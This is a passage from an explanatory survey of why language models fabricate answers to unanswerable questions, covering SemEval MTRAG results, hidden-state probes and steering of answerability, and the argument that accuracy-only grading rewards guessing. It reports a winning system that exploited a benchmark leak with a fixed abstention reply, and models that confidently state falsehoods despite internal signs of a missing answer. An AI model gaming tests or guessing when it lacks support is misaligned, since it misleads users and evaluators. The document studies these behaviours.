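The organisers withheld the answerability labels from the teams, as IBM's *MTRAGEval* page announced. In Task B, however, all 97 unanswerable questions came with an empty list of passages. Bondarenko and colleagues' system replied "I don't have an answer" whenever the list was empty, and got full marks on all 97. For the other questions, it generated replies with seven language models and chose the one that GPT-4o-mini rated as best supported by the passages. The system came first of 26 teams in Task B with a score of 0.783, while the organisers' best baseline, GPT-OSS-120B,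 scored 0.639.

The fixed reply may have raised the score by more than this lead. Unanswerable questions made up 97 of the 429 that counted, or 23%. When Bondarenko and colleagues gave some of their models the unanswerable questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained on 79% and Qwen2.5-32B on 24%. Relying on Haiku instead of the fixed reply would have lowered the score by roughly 0.23 × 0.21 ≈ 0.05 points, and relying on Qwen2.5-32B by roughly 0.23 × 0.76 ≈ 0.17.

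Bondarenko and colleagues reject the idea that the shortcut explains most of their success, because their system also beat its best single model on the answerable questions, by 0.785 to 0.782. But the margin is tiny, and the comparison is with part of their own system, not with other teams' systems. They criticise the shortcut themselves and recommend adding irrelevant passages to unanswerable questions in future tests.

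Their prompt experiments are more informative about why models fabricate. They had Google's Gemini write a prompt based on examples of good replies, which raised the score on 96 practice tasks from 0.721 to 0.757. Gemini then revised the prompt to encourage models to give "the most helpful answer possible" and share partial information. The score fell to 0.648, mainly because the models abstained less on unanswerable questions.

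Choosing the best-supported reply did not help with underspecified questions. The combined system scored 0.37 on them, slightly below the 0.38 that its best single model, GLM-4.6, scored when shown examples of good replies. The passages can fully support an answer about one clinic even if the user meant another.

Task C had no empty lists to exploit, because teams used their own search results. GenAIus placed first of 29 teams with a score of 0.586, about 0.20 below the winning score in Task B. The top two teams put much of their effort into the search. They wrote several versions of each question, combined searches by wording and by meaning, and re-sorted the results before a general-purpose model wrote the reply. The lower scores in Task C may reflect failed searches as well as poorer abstention.

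### When the labels do not fit the search results

In Task C, the answerability label is based on what the annotators found, but the model answers from what its own search returned. If the search misses the answer to an answerable question, a reply that truthfully reports finding no answer scores 0, while a fabricated answer receives a quality score and may earn some credit. If the search finds an answer that the annotators missed, a correct reply also scores 0. Kochergin and Konovalov cite one question labeled unanswerable for which 27 systems retrieved relevant passages.

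Kochergin and Konovalov show that relevant passages are often not marked as relevant. Labeling each set of search results separately, and expecting abstention when it contains no passage marked relevant, therefore fails too. In another dataset, RECOR, a user asks why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. One search returned a document explaining that the meter relies on an enzyme specific to glucose. The dataset listed that document as irrelevant, so a correct answer would have counted as an error.

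They then tested five search methods on the 777 MTRAG questions with at least a partial answer, and had the language model phi-4 judge whether the top five passages contained the answer. With the weakest method, 71% of the result sets had no marked passage, and 23% of those still contained the answer. With the two strongest, 37% to 40% of the sets had no marked passage, and 38% to 40% of those contained the answer. Better search makes the label less reliable, so a model could look worse at abstaining only because it received better passages.

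These percentages depend on phi-4's judgements, which are sometimes wrong. When shown single passages, phi-4 accepted 59% of those that MTRAG's annotators had marked relevant and 8% of those they had rejected. But a test on RECOR supports the main finding. Where phi-4 found an answer in search results that contained no marked passage, the small model Qwen3-4B answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly. Without any documents, it answered 1% correctly, mostly because it abstained as instructed.

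Kochergin and Konovalov recommend judging every set of search results by its content, using models from more than one family. They also advise first testing these models on passages from unrelated conversations. In their own test, phi-4 wrongly found an answer in 4% of the sets, and four smaller models did so in 7% to 31%.

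## Experiments on whether models register a missing answer internally

The team that won Task B of SemEval-2026 found that a prompt encouraging helpfulness made its models abstain less on unanswerable questions. If the wording of a prompt changes how often a model abstains, poor reading cannot be the only cause of fabrication. The model's internal calculations may not distinguish a passage that contains the answer from one that doesn't, which better reading would fix. They may also distinguish the two, but with too little effect on the reply, and better reading would not fix that.

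### Reading answerability from hidden states

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, tested whether these numbers reveal that a question is unanswerable. They used three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters and three datasets:

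- SQuAD 2.0, with its deliberately misleading unanswerable questions.
- Natural Questions, which consists of queries typed into Google. For the unanswerable examples, the researchers paired a query with a similar paragraph that annotators had not marked as containing the answer.
- MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. In the unanswerable examples, similar but unhelpful text takes the place of at least one of them.

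The researchers recorded the last layer's hidden state, h, at the first token of each reply. From 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples, a simple classifier learned a weight for each number in h. It then estimated

P(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers and b is a constant. The classifier sees neither the passage nor the full reply, so it can succeed only if the hidden state already carries the information.

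The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for recognising unanswerable questions. The first two score columns are based on whether the models abstained in their replies.

| Model | Dataset | Replies, ordinary prompt | Replies, told they may abstain | Classifier, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| Flan-T5 | Natural Questions | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| Flan-T5 | MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 |
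| Flan-UL2 | SQuAD 2.0 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 |
| Flan-UL2 | Natural Questions | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 |
| Flan-UL2 | MuSiQue | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 |
| OPT-IML | SQuAD 2.0 | 43.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| OPT-IML | Natural Questions | 21.8 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| OPT-IML | MuSiQue | 17.1 | 54.1 | 75.5 |

With the ordinary prompt, the models answered most of the unanswerable questions, but the classifiers recognised far more of them from the same models' hidden states. The classifiers' scores on Natural Questions are less impressive than they look, because about 69% of its test questions were unanswerable and a program that always predicted "unanswerable" would score 81.6. On SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, the same program would score 66.7 and 57.4, and the classifiers scored 16 to 24 points higher.

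Telling the models that they could abstain greatly improved their replies but, with one exception, hardly changed the classifier's scores. The instruction therefore seems to have affected how the models used the information more than whether they had it. It also lowered F1 on answerable questions by about 8 points on average.

Two further results suggest that the models came close to abstaining even without the instruction. The models generated replies with beam search, which keeps several candidates and returns the most probable one. When Slobodkin and colleagues kept more candidates, an abstention appeared among them more often, although the top reply hardly changed. The hidden states behind fabricated answers also lay between those for answerable questions and those for correct abstentions.

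### Testing whether the model uses the signal

A classifier can find information in a hidden state even if the model doesn't use that information to produce its reply. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change it in the hidden state and see whether the replies change.

Slobodkin and colleagues erased the internal signal of unanswerability to test whether a model's replies depend on it. Their method alters the hidden states as little as possible while removing everything that a linear classifier could use to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. When they applied it to Flan-UL2 on SQuAD 2.0, the F1 of its replies at recognising unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. F1 on answerable questions fell only from 94.1 to 91.8, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. This is direct evidence that the signal affects the model's replies,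 but it comes from one model and one dataset.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tested two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They averaged the hidden states for unanswerable questions and subtracted the average for answerable ones:

v = mean(h for unanswerable) − mean(h for answerable).

The result, v, is a direction in the space of hidden states. A question's score is how far its hidden state extends along v, and a question that scores above a set threshold is classified as unanswerable. The researchers computed v at every layer and several token positions, then kept the version that, when added to the hidden state, most increased the model's chance of replying "unanswerable". The best layers were near the middle of the model.

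The direction detected 82% to 84% of unanswerable questions on the dataset it was derived from, slightly fewer than a classifier like that of Slobodkin and colleagues. On other datasets, the classifier's detection rate fell by about 30 points and the direction's by about 7, probably because the classifier had learned more of the peculiarities of its training data. The researchers examined 100 of the direction's errors and attributed 26 to wrong labels in the datasets.

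Pushing the hidden states strongly along v towards "unanswerable" made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. After an equal push the other way, they abstained on 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction clearly influences abstention, but the experiment doesn't show whether it represents a missing answer specifically or a general tendency to withhold answers. Artificially strengthening either would make a model abstain on answerable questions.

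### Abstaining from small talk

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for a direction common to several kinds of unanswerable question. They computed separate directions for passages that lack the answer, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises. The similarities between these three directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A single shared direction accounted for 55% to 67% of their combined variation, compared with 33% if they had been unrelated.

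The researchers added the shared direction to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B at every token. As a control, they added a random direction of the same strength. The table shows the range of abstention rates across the three models.

| Questions | Unchanged model | Shared direction added | Random direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 0.20–0.24 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.18–0.34 |
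| Ambiguous | 0.00–0.14 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.12–0.16 |
| About recent or changing facts | 0.02–0.44 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.08–0.48 |
| Small talk | 0.08–0.14 | 0.64–0.90 | 0.04–0.10 |
| Answerable, from the three source datasets | 0 | 0.78–1.00 | 0.01–0.12 |

The zero in the last row arises because the researchers chose questions that the unchanged models had answered. The first four rows are based on only 50 prompts each. The lowest rate for small talk, 0.64, came from Qwen, which produced garbled text for 13 of the 50 prompts. Without those, its rate would be 0.86.

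Abstention is appropriate for the first three kinds of question but not for small talk. The unchanged Llama replied to "Hey man, what's up?" with "Not much, just here to help". With the direction added, it replied that there was no earlier conversation or context. Lim and colleagues conclude that the direction may capture a broader tendency to withhold responses. But an artificial signal of missing information might also produce a reply about missing context, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

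A forced abstention can be false. In one example, a passage describes a type of link, OC-48c, that the computer network vBNS installed in 1999, and the question asks what vBNS installed that year. With the SQuAD 2.0 direction added, Llama replied that the text had no information about vBNS installing any OC-48c links in 1999. The reply contains the correct answer but denies that the passage gives it, so it is a hallucination by the standard of support.

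The researchers also subtracted the shared direction on unanswerable questions where the models had correctly abstained. The models still abstained on only 2% to 41% of these questions, depending on the model and dataset. With a random direction, they still abstained on 56% to 84%, so even a random change often turned an abstention into an answer, while it seldom turned an answer into an abstention. The researchers tested only one random direction per model, but the result fits the earlier signs that models abstain by a narrow margin.

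### Answering despite the signal

A model can have clear internal information that an answer is missing and still answer every time. Suppose its score for answering exceeds its score for abstaining by 2.0 when the passage contains the answer and by 0.5 when it does not. The size of the margin perfectly separates the two cases, but the model always answers because the margin is positive in both.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found this pattern in a logic task without passages. A model judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises, as it did in half the trials. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But its margin for "yes" over "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with a score of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance. The output probabilities therefore contained the information, which was lost only when the model chose the more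 probable word. A similar constant bias toward answering would explain why abstentions kept appearing among Flan-T5's runner-up replies.

The same gap appears in models that reason at length before replying. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five such models mathematics problems with missing or defective information and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models abstained on only 17% to 54% of these problems. Classifiers trained on the models' hidden states could usually distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

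The researchers also interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model would otherwise have reasoned until it ran out of space, it correctly abstained at some point. The models could often explain the defect too, but the prompt had asked them why the problem was unanswerable, which revealed that it was. Confidence in "I don't know" was lower in the failed cases than in the successful ones, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the signal was usually too weak to stop the reasoning. They built a program that monitors the signal and encourages abstention when it appears. It raised the abstention rate of one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by only one point.

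*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) tested a family of hypotheses in which a model answers an unanswerable question because one part detects the missing answer and another overrules it. It found no consistent split between parts. On such questions, the hidden states, attention and output probabilities all shifted in the same direction. A weak signal that the answer is missing, competing with a strong preference for answering, fits this better than one part overruling another.

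### A default "can't answer" signal

When a question comes without a passage, the model must recall the answer from its training. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in hidden states that indicate whether a model recognises an entity, such as a person or a film. Changing the hidden states along these directions could make the model decline questions about entities it knew.

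In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how such signals affect Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies. They broke down the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept, and mapped which features strengthen or suppress others.

1. In any exchange with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and favours an apology.
2. An unfamiliar name strengthens them. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no definite record of him.
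3. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. When the user asked about Michael Jordan, the model replied "Basketball".

When the researchers artificially strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The same process can fail without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, although the model could not recall a paper of his. Suppressing these features eventually made it abstain. However, the explanation is incomplete, because the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model abstain on the question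 about Jordan.

This mechanism concerns recall from memory, where familiarity is a rough guide to whether the model has an answer, but it is a poor guide to whether a passage contains one. Ada Marsh is an unfamiliar name, yet the passage says that she was the first keeper of Harrow Point lighthouse, while the QuAC section on the familiar Daffy Duck does not name the star of his first cartoon. A system has to compare the question with the text to abstain correctly. A familiar name could still make a model more likely to answer from memory when the passage lacks the answer, but the Anthropic experiments did not test this because they included no passages.

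Lavi and colleagues' work suggests that models also have a signal based on the passage. One of their four datasets, RepLiQA, uses documents written for the dataset and not published on the web. The model cannot have memorised these documents, so remembering the relevant facts cannot explain why the direction worked on them.

### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Many abstention methods use a single confidence score and withhold any answer that scores below a threshold. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether one score can identify both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. Five models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, each answered 240 or 300 questions from SelfAware, a dataset whose questions come without passages. Half of the questions had definite answers, and the others were unanswerable, for example because they were philosophical or a matter of taste.

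For each question, Wagner recorded two measures of output confidence: the average log probability of the answer's tokens and the model's uncertainty about the first token. He also recorded the hidden state at the end of the question, then trained the same kind of classifier on each source of information. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models.

| Source | Correct or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
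|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Average scores for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, show why a single confidence threshold fails. Wagner put both scores on a standard scale, where a higher score means the model is more confident or the question is more likely to be answerable.

| Score | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Unanswerable questions |
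|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability, from the hidden state | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

The model was about as confident when it answered an unanswerable question as when it gave a wrong answer to an answerable one, so a system cannot use low confidence to decide whether to look up a fact or point out a problem with the question. The answerability score separates those two cases but is almost the same for correct and wrong answers. These scores stayed close even when Wagner left all wrong answers out of the classifier's training, so the similarity did not arise because the classifier had learned to group them.

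The explicit judgements Ren and colleagues collected show a similar separation. On knowledge questions, the models were better at identifying defective questions than at identifying their own limits.

Wagner then compared rules for deciding when to answer. Each rule had to answer no more than 15% of unanswerable questions and give no more than half of the wrong answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the test contained only 16 correct answers. A rule with separate thresholds for confidence and answerability kept 12 of them (75%), while a confidence threshold alone kept 5 (31%). A single threshold on a score combining both signals kept 13. These results are evidence against relying on confidence alone, but not against using one threshold on a combined score.

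The hidden-state scores of 0.97 to 0.99 also exaggerate what the models detect, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions use different vocabulary from its answerable ones. A classifier given only the words of the question scored 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some with false premises. On CREPE, the words alone scored 0.59, output confidence 0.49 to 0.58, and hidden states 0.69 to 0.78, so the internal signal was still present but much weaker.

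Instructions helped less on CREPE than they had with passages. When told to point out false assumptions, Llama 3.1 8B objected to 74% of false premises but also to 57% of sound ones. Wagner then gave that instruction with only 35% of the questions, which he chose using the hidden-state classifier. The model objected to 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones, compared with 26% and 20% when he chose the questions at random.

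Repeated sampling, as in semantic entropy, does not solve the problem either. *DECK* (2026) found that when a model confidently fabricates the same answer to an unanswerable question every time, agreement between samples, token probabilities and a second model's judgement all fail to detect the fabrication. The paper examined the hidden states of only one model, in which the final layer also failed but a middle layer retained a weak signal.

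### When the missing information arrives during a conversation

These experiments used single questions, while in a conversation a question can become answerable when the user supplies a missing detail. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) studied this case with six models and 423 conversations, labelled at 1,661 points for whether the model had enough information to answer. Classifiers trained on hidden states transferred well between two passage-based datasets, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90. But classifiers trained on single questions failed to detect when a question became answerable during a conversation.

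Classifiers trained on the conversations themselves detected missing answers, but no better than a program that considered only which words had occurred. The result therefore gives no evidence that the models' hidden states track answerability across turns in a way that simple word patterns do not. Most of the remaining errors in the replies came from how the models used a clarification after receiving it, rather than from failures of detection. For example, a model might ask which building at Harrow Point the user means, learn that it is the museum, and still give the year the tower opened.

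## The argument that grading rewards guessing

Hidden-state experiments suggest that a model's hidden states can encode that an answer is missing even when the model still tends to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for this tendency. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech.

The first part of the argument is that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus, makes some false statements unavoidable. The second is that later training should remove these errors, but developers compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains.

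The paper opens with a question about Kalai's birthday. The researchers told DeepSeek-V3 to respond only if it knew the date, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. The question comes without a passage, so "hallucination" here means a plausible false statement.

### From judging statements to generating them

The first part starts with a simpler task, called Is-It-Valid, in which a program must classify a statement as valid or as an error. Half of the test statements come from the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume to be free of errors, and the other half are errors chosen at random.

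Any language model can perform this task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. A statement counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.

The result is that a model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies statements. In symbols,

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ.

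- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- err_IIV is the share of test statements that it misclassifies.
- δ measures poor calibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates statements that it accepts and how often those statements occur in the training text.

A model can misclassify statements in two ways, and both lead it to generate errors. If it accepts an error, it gives that error a fairly high probability and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects valid statements, it gives them too little probability. A calibrated model must then spread the missing probability over other statements that it rejects, and most of those are errors because errors far outnumber valid statements. The factor of 2 arises because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

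Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below 1/364, the threshold for 364 wrong dates, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the test statements. There are two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", and δ is 0, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 ≈ 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

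### If 20% of birthdays appear only once

To apply the bound to a whole corpus, Kalai and colleagues estimate how many questions will concern facts missing from it. They use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the probability that the next item is new is roughly the share of items seen exactly once so far.

A model's training text might contain 1,000 statements of birthdays. Some birthdays, such as Einstein's, appear many times, but 200 of the statements concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else. These 200 can be used to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the text. If users ask about people in the same proportions, about 20% of their questions will concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. A base model, which has had only pretraining, should therefore give a false birthday at least about 20% of the time, even though it may well have memorised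 the 200 birthdays it saw once.

The full theorem subtracts some corrections from the share of facts seen once, written sr. For N training examples, it states that with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. With sr = 0.20 and a billion examples, the bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 ≈ 0.19, minus δ. With only a million examples, it drops to about 0.08, so the simple rule of 20% needs a very large corpus.

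### What the bound assumes

The theorem about birthdays requires facts that follow no pattern, which the model can't infer from other knowledge. It also assumes that users' questions resemble those in the training text. Errors in the training text would tend to raise the rate further.

Calibration is the condition that matters most. A model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood. This is consistent with the bound because the model's δ is close to 1. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it accepts, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training should already have made that adjustment. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

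The bound therefore doesn't apply to a finished assistant that has learned to abstain. But adding examples of "I don't know" to the corpus would not be enough to prevent fabrication. In the proof, a calibrated model abstains on unseen facts exactly as often as the training text does. If people had answered 98% of such questions in the text, the model would fabricate answers to about 98% of the questions about facts it had never seen.

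Models can make errors even when the question contains all the information needed to answer it. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to the model being poorly suited to the task.

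### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever p is above 0. On 3,650 questions about birthdays it doesn't know, a model that guesses would score 10 points on average and give 3,640 false answers, while a model that abstains would score 0.

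OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks ahead by two points, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

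To find out how common such scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks taken from four prominent leaderboards.

| Benchmarks | How they score a reply | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Equivalence to the reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or equivalence to the reference answer | None |
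| IFEval | Whether the reply follows the instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | Whether a software fix passes its tests | None |
| WildBench | A language model's rating from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Under its grading instructions, a reply that gives no meaningful help scores 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

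The survey supports the claim that prominent tests give abstention little or no credit. The argument also depends on developers choosing models and training methods by these scores, and the evidence for that is less direct. Kalai and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the same benchmarks, but they do not document a case in which a developer rejected a more cautious model because its accuracy was lower. GPT-5-thinking-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA.

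### Penalties and confidence thresholds

The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, because an error loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

The penalty makes t the confidence threshold. Answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

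which is above 0 when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides gives p − pt > t − pt, and therefore p > t.

The table works through three thresholds for a model that is 80% sure of its answer.

| Threshold t | Penalty t/(1 − t) | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 | Abstain |

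The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. That penalty would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, gives the correct value of 3.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school and university entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add that test designers should state the penalty openly, so that the same model can guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. They also recommend building penalties into the benchmarks that developers already use, because a few separate hallucination tests have little influence when many others reward guessing.

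With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the SimpleQA scores reported by OpenAI become 22 − 26 = −4 for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 24 − 75 = −51 for o4-mini. This reverses the ranking, but both models score below one that always abstains, which would get 0.

### A trial with four models

The 2026 paper tests whether the proposed scoring would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In this method, a model answers each question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the model gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

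The researchers applied this check to four models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each cell in the table gives the result without the check, then with it. The percentages of correct and wrong answers come from a run without stated scoring rules, and the wrong-answer percentages are calculated from the published scores. The last column gives the score, multiplied by 100, when the prompt described scoring equivalent to a penalty of 1.

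| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Score with stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 14 → 17 |

The check removed many errors from every model but also some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under the stated rule, it improved all four scores. The scores improved even when the rule included no penalty, because the researchers then used a different prompt that selected the better of the two answers instead of allowing abstention.

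Stating the rule didn't make the models cautious enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

A second comparison shows how strongly instructions can affect abstention. Without a grading rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. When told that only correct answers earned credit, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly, and abstained on 1.5%. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the additional answers were correct, so the model had mostly been right to abstain.

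The two experiments show that accuracy penalises a useful method and that models respond to stated incentives. They do not show that accuracy-based grading caused the models to guess, because neither experiment trained a model under different grading rules.

### Why grading doesn't fully explain fabricated answers about passages

The proof that guessing is always the better strategy assumes that every abstention scores 0. This assumption doesn't hold for QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and MTRAG, which give full credit for correct abstention.

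Yet Li and colleagues found that systems trained on QuAC's own examples still answered many of its unanswerable questions. Abstention didn't count as a failure in either the training examples or the metric, so grading can't be the only cause of the guessing.

The argument is more plausible for chat models, whose developers optimise for many tests at once. In Nvidia's ChatQA comparison, for example, unanswerable questions counted so little towards the average score that a developer choosing models by that score would have had little reason to improve abstention. Letting a model search for documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess when the search fails.

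The pretraining bound also fits questions about a passage less well than questions about birthdays. A model cannot infer a birthday it has never seen, but it can check whether a passage contains an answer by reading it. If the model gets this wrong, Kalai and colleagues' account of models poorly suited to a task would cover the error, as it does for letter counting, but their estimate based on facts seen once would not.

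A penalty for wrong answers would help only if the model's confidence fell when the answer was missing. If a model mistakes Marsh's "nineteen years" of service for her age and is 95% confident, it should still answer at a threshold of 90%. Wagner's results suggest this is a real difficulty, because output confidence poorly predicted whether a question was answerable.

Language models sometimes guess even when the prompt allows them to abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models to classify how much was known about each of 200 invented species. The prompt allowed "NA" for unknown species, but the models assigned a level of knowledge in 33.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. Developers of all these models face much the same public benchmarks, so differences in training or ability must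 account for much of that range.

### Objections and replies

Some critics think hallucination needs no special explanation. InfoQ (2025) quotes a reader of the forum Hacker News who argued that a predictive model will naturally make some wrong predictions. This agrees with the first part of the argument, which treats hallucinations as ordinary statistical errors, but it doesn't explain why later training fails to teach models to withhold their least reliable predictions.

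InfoQ also reports that Rebecca Parsons, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, says "all an LLM does is produce hallucinations" and that people find some of them useful. By this definition, a correct birthday is also a hallucination, and no grading rule could reduce the number of hallucinations. The definition highlights that a model produces true and false answers by the same process. But a user still needs to know whether the date is right, and a model that abstains more selectively would give fewer false dates.

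Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) raise a mathematical objection in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, arguing that hallucination is inevitable for any model that a computer can run.

1. List all possible models and all possible questions, and match the first model with the first question, the second with the second, and so on.
2. For each pair, define the correct answer as something other than what the model outputs.
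3. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question.

OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that would never hallucinate. It would answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do arithmetic with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else.

The disagreement is largely about definitions. Mohsin and colleagues count any output that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, and in this proof that includes "I don't know". In another of their proofs, the model must answer yes or no when asked whether a computer program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. The proofs show that no model can answer every question correctly, which Kalai and colleagues accept, but not that a model has to state falsehoods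 when it is allowed to abstain. Mohsin and colleagues also agree with part of the grading argument, since they list benchmarks that reward confident fabrication among the causes of hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. One concerns invented references to books and articles, a well-known kind of hallucination. Publications usually appear many times in training text, so few of them should count as facts seen once. The 2026 paper suggests that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. The bound allows for such errors because it is only a minimum, but it doesn't predict them.

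Stated thresholds are also unrealistic in that users seldom specify how sure a model should be before it answers. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, and a wrong expansion of an acronym matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Good performance with stated penalties would not show that a model can judge that harm itself. The division into correct answers, errors and abstentions also leaves out hedged replies such as "probably in autumn".

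### AA-Omniscience and the newest models

Some prominent tests now penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore equals the credit for a correct one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. The benchmark tests recall of facts, so its results don't directly show how models handle unanswerable questions about a passage.

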